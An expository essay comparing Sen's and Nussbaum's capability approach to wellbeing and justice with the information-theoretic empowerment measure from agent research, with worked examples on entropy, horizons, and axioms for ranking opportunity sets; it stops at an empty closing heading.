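# Sen's and Nussbaum's capabilities compared with information-theoretic empowerment

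## What do Sen and Nussbaum mean by a capability, and which capabilities count?

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives go by what they are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has since built a theory of justice on it. Information-theoretic empowerment also measures how much someone can do, but as the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into future states. Sen and Nussbaum judge a person's options by how valuable they are, which plays no part in calculating empowerment.

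Sen came to the idea of capability by asking what people who favour equality should want to equalise. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) examined two standard answers. One is utility, meaning pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. The other is what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods: the rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and social bases of self-respect that any rational person would want. Sen considered a disabled man who gets less satisfaction than other people from any given income, and less from each additional pound. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of satisfaction, will give this man less money than his neighbours because the money produces more satisfaction elsewhere. Under Rawls's principle, he gets neither more nor less because of his disability. A rule that equalises each person's total satisfaction does help him, but Sen then supposed that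 the man is as content as anyone else because he has a jolly disposition, or aspirations so low that "his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow in the sky". If he also has the same goods as everyone else, any claim he still has to help must rest on something other than utility or primary goods. Sen proposed that it rests on his inability to move about.

Sen called abilities of this kind "basic capabilities". His examples included the ability to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothes and shelter, and to take part in the life of the community. The argument will not persuade readers who think that a cheerful man with an ordinary income has no claim on anyone, because it relies on the intuition that he does. Sen himself said that his objections to utility and primary goods could be right even if his own proposal was wrong.

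### From a bicycle to a capability set

A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Functionings are activities and states, such as getting about or being nourished. A commuter who could cycle to work but catches the bus has the capability to cycle without the functioning. Sen usually illustrates the approach with a bicycle, a resource that interests people because it can take them places. How far it takes a particular person depends on conversion factors, which *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides into three groups. Some are personal, so someone who learned to ride as a child gets a lot of mobility from a bicycle, while someone without legs gets none. Others are social, such as a custom that keeps women from riding, or environmental, such as the state of the roads.

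Owning or enjoying a bicycle is not the same as being able to get around on it. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a person without legs might happen to find a bicycle delightful but would still lack transport. Sen (1985) gives a similar example about food in *The Standard of Living*. He compares two poor men, one of whom earns and eats more but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thought it was clear that this man has the lower standard of living, despite his higher income.

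Conversion also explains why a person can need a higher income in a rich country than in a poor one to reach the same functionings. Adam Smith noticed in the eighteenth century that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame vary with local custom. In a richer society those clothes cost more, and so do visiting friends and keeping up with what others are talking about.

Sen's capabilities depend as much on the world outside a person as on the skills and powers that "capability" refers to in ordinary English. A woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capability to vote if her nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there.

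Sen's definition of a capability set is stricter than the account so far, which treats opportunities one at a time, as people tend to. The set contains whole bundles of functionings. Each bundle is a life the person could lead, and the person chooses one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a low-skilled single parent in a society without decent social provision. She could hold a job that feeds the family, with long hours and a long commute, or she could stay at home and give her children the care they need. If we write each life as a pair, with the job first and the care second, and use 1 for a functioning achieved and 0 for one missed, her capability set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). A mother with a good nursery next door might have the same two options when they are listed separately, but her set also contains (1, 1), so comparing only the lists would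 wrongly suggest that the two women are equally free.

A person's capability set can also depend on what someone else chooses, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Kaushik Basu. Two spouses may each be able to hold a demanding job, but if they have small children, only one of them can do so at a time. Adding up their two sets would therefore overstate what the household can do.

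### Fasting, starving and two kinds of freedom

To show why the bundles a person doesn't choose still matter, Sen compares two people who are equally undernourished. One is very poor and has nothing to eat, and the other is fasting for religious reasons. Their functionings are the same in terms of nourishment, but only the one who is fasting could eat.

Sen also made the point with a more abstract example, in which someone chooses A from four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and then the other three disappear. He thought it "not absurd" to see some loss here, even though the person would have chosen A anyway. He offered two ways of recording that loss. The first gives the options not chosen some value of their own, while giving special importance to the life the person actually leads. The second, which he found more illuminating, describes functionings more richly, so that choosing A when B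 is available counts as a different "refined" functioning from choosing A when it is not. Fasting then differs from starving, because the description of the life itself includes the freedom to choose. In both cases, Sen cares about how good the alternatives are, not just how many there are.

Sen also distinguishes freedoms by their purpose. Well-being freedom is the freedom to achieve the functionings that make up one's well-being. Agency freedom is the freedom to bring about whatever one values and has reason to value, which may do nothing for one's well-being or even damage it. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice, in dangerous places and without a steady income, exercises agency freedom but lowers their own well-being. Someone who dies for a cause may have achieved a great deal as an agent. The abstract of Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-Being,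 Agency and Freedom*, describes well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other.

The distinction between well-being and agency matters in practice. An adviser concerned only with the campaigner's well-being would recommend the career, and that would be good advice about well-being. Agency goals can range widely, and Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, lists examples from being well nourished to owning a sports car, protecting the environment and "the demise of her enemies". The goals must be the person's own, though on Sen's account she need not always achieve them herself. Nussbaum recognises the ideas behind the distinction but argues against drawing it. Keleher thinks the disagreement is shallow, since both Sen and Nussbaum care about agency and about enlarging the set of lives open to people.

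### How value comes in for Sen

A person does and is an endless number of things, so choosing some of them as functionings worth looking at already involves a value judgement. Capability theorists disagree about whether that judgement belongs in the definition of a capability. Some reserve the word for opportunities that are worth having. Others use it neutrally, so that a husband's ability to beat his wife is a capability, and so is a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid. They point out that a researcher who studies domestic violence needs a word for the husband's ability. The choice of definition matters less than one might expect, because anyone who adopts the neutral one and wants to judge how well people live must still decide which capabilities are valuable.

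For Sen, the capabilities that count are freedoms to achieve what people "have reason to value". He chose this phrase to avoid two extremes. Measuring only resources ignores what people value, while simply taking their word for it leaves no room for mistakes, such as valuing a smoking habit that harms them. The phrase is ambiguous, and Khader and Kosko, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, find three readings of it. A woman may have reason to value something because she has reasoned her way to valuing it, because she would value it after proper reflection or public debate, or because it is valuable whatever she thinks. On the third reading, Sen is much closer to having a theory of the good life than he usually sounds. His repeated appeals to public reasoning fit the second reading best.

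Agreeing on what to value leaves open how much each thing counts. Sen, unusually for an economist, accepts a ranking with gaps. He starts with dominance, which ranks one life above another if it has more of some valued functioning and no less of any. Dominance needs no weights and settles many comparisons between the very rich and the very poor, but it cannot rank two lives when each is better in some respect. Sen's comparison of China and India in the early 1980s is an example. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two thirds of Chinese people could read, against about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61, and its citizens had less access to news, so dominance ranks neither country above the other. Sen thought the separate comparisons were more informative than national income, especially as the World Bank's income and growth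 figures for the two countries turned out to contradict each other.

The next step is to allow weights, but only as ranges. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health, so they all accept that literacy's weight, *w*, lies between 1/5 and 1/2. A life with one unit of literacy and two of health is worth *w* + 2, and a life with two of literacy and one of health is worth 2*w* + 1. The difference is 1 − *w*, which is positive for every weight in the range, so all four prefer the healthier life, even though dominance could not rank the two.

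Other comparisons remain unsettled. Suppose someone offers three units of literacy in exchange for one of health. The exchange is worth 3*w* − 1, which is a gain at a weight of 1/2, makes no difference at 1/3 and is a loss at 1/4 or 1/5. The four people disagree, so on Sen's method the two lives should be left unranked. If further discussion narrowed the range to between 1/5 and 1/4, the exchange would be a clear loss. In general, one life ranks above another when it scores higher under every weight still under consideration, so more pairs of lives can be ranked as the range narrows. Sen did not consider the remaining gaps a defect, writing that "There is no great failure in the inability to babble."

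Sen allowed for two sources of weights. In self-evaluation, they come from a person's own valuations. In standard-evaluation, they come from standards widely shared in a society. Which is better depends on the purpose. For a study of poverty in Britain, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked the public which goods and activities people need, and found considerable agreement. By the resulting standard, five million adults and two and a half million children fell short. The method works where people agree, but it accepts current opinions without evaluating them.

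### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum puts value in at an earlier stage and with much less hesitation. She begins with the idea of human dignity, asks what a life worthy of that dignity requires, and answers with a list. The version in Nussbaum (2003), *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, has ten entries, given here in shortened form:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
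2. Bodily health, including reproductive health, nourishment and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: freedom of movement, safety from violence, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, cultivated by education and with freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without a blight of fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on one's plans.
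7. Affiliation: living with and for others, and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in decisions) and material (property and work).

Each capability on Nussbaum's list has a threshold, and a society that leaves any citizen below it falls short of full justice, however rich the society is. Nussbaum leaves the exact thresholds to democratic debate. She calls her theory partial because she says little about what justice requires above them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no country yet meets the standard, though Nussbaum has suggested that Finland may be close.

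In Nussbaum's view, the capabilities on her list differ in kind, and a surplus of one does not make up for falling below the threshold for another. The four people in the example of literacy and health all assume that a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other, though they disagree about how large the gain must be. Nussbaum accepts that a government may have to attend to some capabilities first for practical reasons, but she thinks it still wrongs the citizens who go without the rest.

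Nussbaum also distinguishes three levels of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate capacities from which the others develop, such as a newborn's capacity for language, which needs years of fostering. (Sen uses the same phrase differently, for the elementary things a person must be able to do to escape poverty.) Internal capabilities are a person's developed abilities, such as the ability to speak and argue in public. Combined capabilities are these abilities together with circumstances that allow their exercise. Nussbaum's list is of combined capabilities. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she explains that by essential capabilities she means internal formation together with external possibility. The distinction helps identify what a person lacks. In many countries, women have the right on paper to take part in politics but face violence if they leave the house.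 An educated woman in that position has the internal capability but not the combined one, and more schooling will not give it to her.

### Should there be a list at all?

Nussbaum thinks that Sen needs a list too. She objects that he writes as though freedom were a single good, of which more is always better, and she gives counterexamples. Some freedoms reduce others. When rich people are free to give large sums to political campaigns, everyone else's vote is worth less, and when firms are free to pollute, other people lose clean air and water. Other freedoms are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, and some are bad, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife where the law does not forbid it.

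Nussbaum also argues that willingness to pay doesn't measure how important a freedom is. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal to ride without a helmet, whereas many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some would want to be paid for voting. By that measure, the freedom to ride without a helmet would be more important than the right to vote. Nussbaum considers it obvious that only the right to vote is a matter of basic justice, so the ranking has to come from a view about what matters.

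Sen replied in a public discussion in Bielefeld in July 2001 that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, just as male strength is good in itself though men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, and her argument is stronger on this point. The freedom to put up a sign barring black customers is unjust by its very description, so it is not a good thing put to bad use.

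Sen thinks the people whose lives are at issue should decide which capabilities count, because theory by itself cannot decide for them. He therefore refuses to defend "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities" that theorists have drawn up without public discussion. But he has always been willing to use particular selections of capabilities for particular purposes. He helped devise the United Nations' Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to longevity, schooling and income, though its crudeness bothered him.

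Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, separates the capability approach, which is a general framework, from the particular theories that people build with it. Part of the quarrel over listing capabilities comes from confusing the two. No single list could serve for a poverty survey in one country, an aid project in another and a theory of justice, so it makes no sense to demand one from the framework. But a theory of justice has to specify what people are entitled to, so Nussbaum's demand for a list has force there. Robeyns still sees room to disagree about whether to select capabilities by philosophical argument or by a procedure in which the people affected take part. The philosopher Morten Byskov has counted at least fourteen methods in the literature, several of which combine the two.

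Nussbaum anticipates the objection that each nation should draw up its own list. She agrees that nations should work out the details and put the list into effect, but not that they should determine what is right. She argues that saying girls have a claim to education only where their nation thinks so would mean surrendering to the kind of subjective preference that Sen has spent his career opposing. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, for example, made justified demands long before most people accepted them.

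### Why not simply ask people what they want?

Sen and Nussbaum both reject the economists' way of avoiding this dispute, which is to count an option as valuable when people want it and to call people well off when they get what they want. Their reason is that people come to want what they can get. Sen's examples are the battered slave, the hopeless destitute and the "tamed housewife", who lack the courage to desire much and may well satisfy the few desires they have. Measured by satisfied desire, they would count as well off. The term for desires shaped in this way is adaptive preferences.

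Sen does not deny that the strength of different people's desires can be compared. He objects that the comparison is distorted, because desires depend on hope and some people have less hope than others. He accepts that what someone desires is often good evidence of what that person values, but he treats desiring and valuing as different activities. It makes sense to say that one desires a thing because one values it, and it is rather odd to say that one values it because one desires it. People can also learn to be happy without something they still value, so Sen can look at what they value when their satisfaction is misleading. Observed choices are no safer a guide to well-being, because people choose things for the sake of their country, their football team or a great-aunt, and the effect on their own well-being may be incidental.

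Nussbaum applies the point to women whose preferences have adjusted to second-class status. A government that takes those preferences as its standard will be biased towards leaving things as they are. Nussbaum (2014) also argues that when a society offers people capabilities, it encourages them to hope and so prevents pessimistic preferences from forming.

This is a problem for Sen's reliance on public reasoning. If poverty and subordination can shrink what people desire, they can presumably also shrink what people say they value, so a public debate among citizens who grew up with an injustice may end up approving it. Sen can appeal instead to what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection", but somebody has to judge whether the reflection was fearless enough. Nussbaum's case for fixing some content in advance is strongest here. She makes it with women in mind, since many traditional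 accounts of justice treated their lower standing as fair.

### The charge of paternalism

Rejecting satisfied desire as a measure of well-being raises the question of who is entitled to overrule a person's desires. Sen's first response is that declining to go by someone's happiness or desires does not yet overrule them, because their own considered judgement may differ from both. On his account, paternalism becomes an issue when that judgement is set aside, and self-evaluation, as Sen describes it, doesn't set it aside.

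Rawls's deeper objection was that justice should be neutral between different ideas of the good life, and judging what people achieve requires a view of what is worth achieving. He thought a state should instead share out all-purpose means fairly and leave people to decide how to use them. Sen answered that equal means are not neutral in their effects. Two people with the same idea of a good life and the same resources may have very unequal chances of living it if one of them is disabled. This is a good argument against considering only resources, but it does not show that one can judge capabilities without taking a position on what is good. Sen's phrase "reason to value" suggests that one cannot.

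The charge applies more strongly to Nussbaum, who specifies what the goods are. Her main reply is that governments should aim to secure capabilities, not functionings. The Amish in the United States believe it is wrong to take part in political life, so compulsory voting would violate their convictions, but they support the right to vote. Similarly, a government must ensure that everyone has enough to eat while leaving people free to fast for religious reasons. This reply answers the fear that a state with a list of capabilities will push people into approved ways of living. It is a weaker answer to someone who objects to the ranking itself and would rather the state spent its money on something outside her list of ten. The reply also does not apply to infants and people with advanced dementia, who cannot choose whether to be nourished. For them, most theorists take the functioning itself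 as the goal.

Nussbaum's second reply is that the list is open to revision and deliberately abstract. Legislatures and courts fill in the details according to their own history, so Germany may reasonably restrict some speech that the United States allows. Critics have noticed, however, that the list has changed rather little. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that the list still looked much like Nussbaum's original Aristotelian one after years of discussion across cultures. The development economist Frances Stewart thought it reflected the values of a present-day American liberal. The lack of change weakens the appeal to openness as a safeguard, but it does not refute the list, which may have survived discussion because it was right.

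The third reply borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. Nussbaum offers the list for political purposes only, without any religious or metaphysical foundation, and claims that people with very different views of life could each accept it for their own reasons. This claim is partly a prediction, and philosophers have objected both that it misdescribes her theory and that the list leaves too little for democratic deliberation to decide. The philosopher Rutger Claassen has defended her against the second objection, arguing that a philosopher who proposes a list is contributing to public debate and has no power to close it. Nussbaum also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She believes that it holds for every country, but would permit military or economic sanctions only in very grave cases involving recognised crimes against humanity, and otherwise relies on persuasion.

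## What does information-theoretic empowerment measure, and how neutral is it?

Empowerment comes from research on how an animal or a robot could choose sensibly when it has no task, a different problem from Sen's and Nussbaum's.

Engineers usually guide an artificial agent with a utility function, which scores how desirable situations are, and they have to design a new one for each task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single function that would suit any agent. They started from biology. One wrong move can kill an animal, but natural selection works through deaths in fairly small populations and seems too crude to shape every decision. They suggested that organisms may also have some general guide to which situations are better. Sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all let the organism that has them do more. Othello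 players similarly learned to prefer positions that gave them more moves.

Counting moves is not enough, because several moves may have the same result, and one move may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues dealt with both problems by borrowing from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication.

### States, actions and bits

A state describes a situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do that may change it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance, and a horizon is the number of steps ahead that a calculation covers. A common example is an agent on a floor of square tiles. Its state is the tile it occupies, and at each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. "Always go north" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to decide between going north and staying. A horizon of five means calculating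 where the agent can be after five steps.

Entropy measures how uncertain a value is before one learns it. If the possible values *x* have probabilities *p*(*x*), the entropy is H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely doors has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

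Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action *A* and a resulting state *S*, it is I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S*|*A*), where H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the state and H(*S*|*A*) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the action. For example, a box has two buttons and two lamps, and a woman presses each button half the time. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light. If each button always lights its own lamp, knowing which one she pressed removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamps light at random regardless of the button, knowing which one she pressed removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0.

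Mutual information depends on her habits as well as on the box. If she presses the left button nine times in ten, the mutual information for the perfect box falls to 0.47 bits, because an observer could usually have guessed which lamp would light. Channel capacity doesn't depend on her habits, because it is the largest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could produce. For the perfect box, it is 1 bit. Communications engineers use it to describe how much information a noisy line can carry.

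Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as the message sent, and the state that the agent later senses as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

*E* = max I(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ)

Here *A*ⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, and *S*ₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors register at the end of it. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the possible sequences. The value usually depends on the agent's starting state, so empowerment can be used to rank states, and an agent without a task can head for the highest-ranked ones.

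### From full control to none

When every sequence has one certain result, H(*S*|*A*) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the result. That entropy is greatest when the agent makes all the reachable states equally likely, so with *k* reachable states, empowerment is log₂ *k*, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also called *Empowerment*. On an open floor, the agent can reach 5 tiles in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, which gives 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 five-step sequences, but most end on the same tile as another sequence and so don't increase empowerment. This is close to how some economists count options, except that empowerment uses a logarithm, so each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit.

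If every action leads to the same state, *k* is 1 and empowerment is zero. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it. They suggest treating death the same way. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to avoid predators without a separate instruction to stay alive. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* contains an example from physics, a lattice in which each site can flip between up and down. A site has 1 bit of empowerment when its neighbours lean one way, because flipping reverses what it senses, and 0 bits when they are evenly split, because flipping then changes nothing.

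Unpredictable outcomes do not in themselves increase empowerment. A roulette wheel can stop in any of 37 places, but if nothing a gambler does affects where it stops, the wheel's 5.2 bits of entropy add nothing to his empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that mutual information combines the variety of outcomes with control over them.

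Most actions give only partial control. Suppose the box lights the wrong lamp one time in ten. The best pattern is still to press each button half the time, so the entropy of the result is 1 bit. For someone who knows which button she pressed, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is 0.47 bits, the same as for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes nearly half the capacity because nobody can tell from a lamp whether it lit by mistake. A box that lit the wrong lamp nine times in ten would also score 0.53 bits, because someone who knew about the fault could press the other button.

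### What an agent could do and what it does

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains. Empowerment resembles a capability in this respect. Someone who fasts with food in the house, for example, keeps whatever empowerment comes from being able to eat.

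Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and future states under the agent's actual behaviour, rather than the maximum over possible behaviours, so it can never exceed empowerment. If the woman with the faulty box presses the left button nine times in ten, her effective empowerment is 0.21 bits, although her empowerment is still 0.53. If she always presses it, because she always wants the left lamp, her effective empowerment is zero. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that maximising this information requires varying one's actions randomly, which is of no use to a person pursuing a definite goal. Low effective empowerment may therefore mean either that a person has little control or that she knows exactly what she wants.

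Maximising empowerment and maximising effective empowerment also lead to different behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If the robot seeks states of high empowerment, it climbs to the top and stays there, because the top offers the most routes down. If it maximises effective empowerment, it sets off down the hill by various routes. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) treats empowerment as a measure of a state, and effective empowerment as a measure of a set of policies from that state. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment by searching for the behaviour with the highest effective empowerment and using its score.

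The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. Suppose a traveller's train to town leaves from platform 1 or platform 2 with equal probability. She can go to either platform or stay home, and we record only whether she ends up in town. If she has to choose before the platform is announced, either platform gets her to town half the time, and her empowerment is only 0.32 bits. If she can wait for the announcement, she can choose whether she ends up in town, and her empowerment is 1 bit.

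Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most cases, and most early work used the open-loop version because it is easier to compute. The closed-loop version is more natural for people, who adjust their plans all the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version that measures the information carried into the whole path of states, not only the last state as in the original. Ji and colleagues also let the agent react, but they replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, so that distant states count for less.

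Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Suppose the wires in the perfect box are equally likely to be crossed or uncrossed. If the woman knows which, she can choose which lamp to light and has 1 bit of empowerment. If she does not know, each button is equally likely to light either lamp, and she has no empowerment. Researchers use many variants of the measure, so two published values are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

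### Who decides what counts as a different state?

Klyubin and colleagues claim that empowerment is universal because it does not depend on a task or on what actions and states mean. This is correct in one sense, because the formula has no term for value. Replacing a pleasant state with a dreadful one leaves the score unchanged, provided the agent can reach it just as reliably and distinguish it just as well from the others. Klyubin and colleagues accept that if an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash of light and see it, empowerment would favour keeping its eyes and its ability to flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

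Applying the formula requires first deciding which states count as different. Klyubin and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if one looks only at the page, but not if one also looks at the hands. They distinguish states by what the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this control does not count if the patient never perceives any effect of it. This approach works well for a real animal or robot, whose body determines what it can sense, but less well in a simulation or a mathematical model, where the researcher chooses the sensors.

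Changing what the sensor registers can change which states rank highest, even when the environment and the agent's physical abilities stay the same. In an experiment from the 2005 companion paper, an agent moves around an open floor with a box it can push, and the horizon is five steps. If the sensor registers only the agent's position, every tile scores 5.93 bits. If it also registers the box's position, distant tiles still score 5.93 bits, but tiles near the box score up to 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same tile can leave the box in different places.

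Leaving something out is sometimes harmless. When the box is fixed to the floor, the scores are the same whether or not the sensor registers it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes the related point that the actions that maximise empowerment do not depend on features that actions cannot affect. A researcher can therefore ignore the weather on a distant planet without judging it unimportant. The difficulty is with the things an agent can affect, which are also the things that matter when we ask how free someone is.

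Dividing the same variable differently can reverse which of two states has more empowerment. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves 0.2 in either direction along a line, in a model that rounds positions to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has none. If the model rounds down instead, 1.3 and 1.7 both become 1, while 0.8 becomes 0 and 1.2 becomes 1, so the agent has no empowerment at 1.5 and 1 bit at 1.0. Because every point on the line is like every other, Salge and colleagues call such differences artefacts unless the rounding matches what the agent can sense.

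Making the divisions as fine as possible does not avoid the problem, because the capacity of a continuous channel can be infinite when actions and sensors are perfectly precise and there is no noise. Garg and colleagues use a fixed number of behaviours, so their measure stays finite, but without noise it reaches its maximum whenever the behaviours follow separate paths, however close together the paths are. They therefore add random noise to the actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the sensors. In either case, the amount of noise, like the size of the divisions, determines how far apart two outcomes must be before the difference between them counts for much.

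Fine distinctions can also have little to do with usefulness. Ji and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, a state can have unlimited empowerment but give an agent almost no advantage in earning rewards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If the possible states are "clean" and "dirty", control over the room gives at most 1 bit of empowerment. If they include the position of every particle, someone who can only push dust around may score far higher than someone who can clean the room.

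### How far ahead to look

The horizon can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a prisoner stands in the middle of a closed cell, three tiles by three, and a walker stands in a dead end whose only exit leads to the edge of a large field. With a one-step horizon, the prisoner ranks higher, with five reachable tiles (2.32 bits), because the walker can only stay or step forward (1 bit). With a three-step horizon, the walker ranks higher, with ten reachable tiles (3.32 bits) to the prisoner's nine (3.17 bits), and the gap keeps growing as the horizon lengthens.

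A very long horizon has the opposite fault. In a maze of 100 connected tiles, an agent with enough time can reach any tile from any other, so every tile scores the same 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent with unlimited power and knowledge has no reason to prefer one state to another. The scores are also equal if the sensor records every action the agent has taken, because each sequence then counts as a different result. Empowerment can differ between states only when the agent's powers and senses are limited, and someone has to choose those limits when building a model.

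A well-known demonstration by Klyubin and colleagues involved all of these choices. They simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top, a system engineers often use to test control methods. At each step, the program pushed the cart in whichever direction led to higher expected empowerment. This kept the pole upright, although the program had not been instructed to balance it. But the researchers had chosen a sensor that registered only the pole's angle, one of the four variables that describe the system. They had also divided the angle into 101 equal ranges and set a horizon of ten pushes. Choosing the angle favours balancing, which requires controlling that angle. This choice does not explain the whole result, because the sensor gives no angle priority over another. The physics also matters, because once the pole leans too far, no sequence of pushes changes where it ends up, and empowerment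 drops to zero.

A pendulum driven by the same principle gives more varied results. Salge and colleagues report that it typically swings up and balances, but with a different time step or limit on the motor's power, it may swing back and forth or rest at the bottom. A strong motor can move the pendulum from the bottom to all the relevant positions, so there is less to gain from balancing at the top.

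Anyone who models a person's options must leave out most of the differences that the person can perceive, and choosing which to keep requires some view of what is important in that person's life. One could try to avoid this choice by following the 2005 proposal and counting every difference that the person's body allows them to perceive. But people can perceive far more than they care about, including the order of the books on a shelf and which hand turned a page, so the measure would mostly reflect control over trifles.

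## Can freedom be measured by counting options?

Economists met the same difficulty in a simpler setting. They ignored states, sensors and horizons and looked only at opportunity sets, which are lists of the options open to a person. They asked when one set offers more freedom than another because they were dissatisfied with the usual practice of judging a choice by the chosen option alone. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. By the usual method, she does equally well whether she picks engineering from a wide range of good occupations or engineering is the only job open to her.

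If Jill can take every job open to her brother and some others, she has at least as much freedom as he does. But in most cases, each person has some options the other lacks, so comparing their freedom requires a further principle.

### From three axioms to a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms, or basic conditions, that a ranking of opportunity sets should satisfy:

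1. Indifference between sets with one option: {*x*} and {*y*} offer the same freedom, whatever *x* and *y* are.
2. Strict monotonicity: {*x*, *y*} offers more freedom than {*x*} alone.
3. Independence: if *z* belongs to neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* exactly when *A* with *z* added offers at least as much as *B* with *z* added.

The first axiom reflects the idea that a person with only one option has no choice, and so no freedom of choice, however pleasant that option is. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever *A* ranks at least as high as *B*, and *B* as *C*, *A* also ranks at least as high as *C*.) It ranks sets by the number of options in them, a rule that Pattanaik and Xu themselves called a "naive principle".

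For example, suppose the options are four jobs: nurse, teacher, farmer and pilot. The first axiom makes {nurse} tie with {teacher}. Independence allows us to add farmer to both, so {nurse, farmer} ties with {teacher, farmer}. The first axiom also makes {farmer} tie with {pilot}, and adding teacher to both makes {teacher, farmer} tie with {teacher, pilot}. So {nurse, farmer} ties with {teacher, pilot}, although the two sets have no job in common. Repeating these steps produces a tie between any two sets of the same size. Strict monotonicity puts {nurse, teacher} above {nurse}, and adding farmer to both puts a set of three above a set of two. The same method works for larger sets, so the ranking depends only on the number of jobs in each set.

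The first axiom excludes the quality of options from the ranking, and independence extends this from single options to sets of every size. Foster shows that strict monotonicity, which treats any second option as a gain in freedom, even a useless one, matters surprisingly little. If we require only that a second option never reduces freedom, just one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If we also keep only half of independence, so that adding the same option to both sets preserves their ranking but removing one need not, the remaining rules count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. None of these rules depends on what the options are.

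Empowerment gives the same ranking when each option leads with certainty to a different outcome. A person with *k* options then has log₂ *k* bits of empowerment. Each further option adds less than the one before, but this does not affect the result because the theorem concerns only the order of the sets.

The two rankings differ when different options lead to the same outcome. Suppose someone adds a third button to the box with two lamps, and it also lights the left lamp. A woman with only the left button or only the right button has zero empowerment. Adding the third button to the left one leaves her at zero, but adding it to the right one gives her 1 bit, because she can then choose which lamp to light. Adding the same option to two tied sets breaks the tie, which violates independence.

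### Terrible options and near-duplicates

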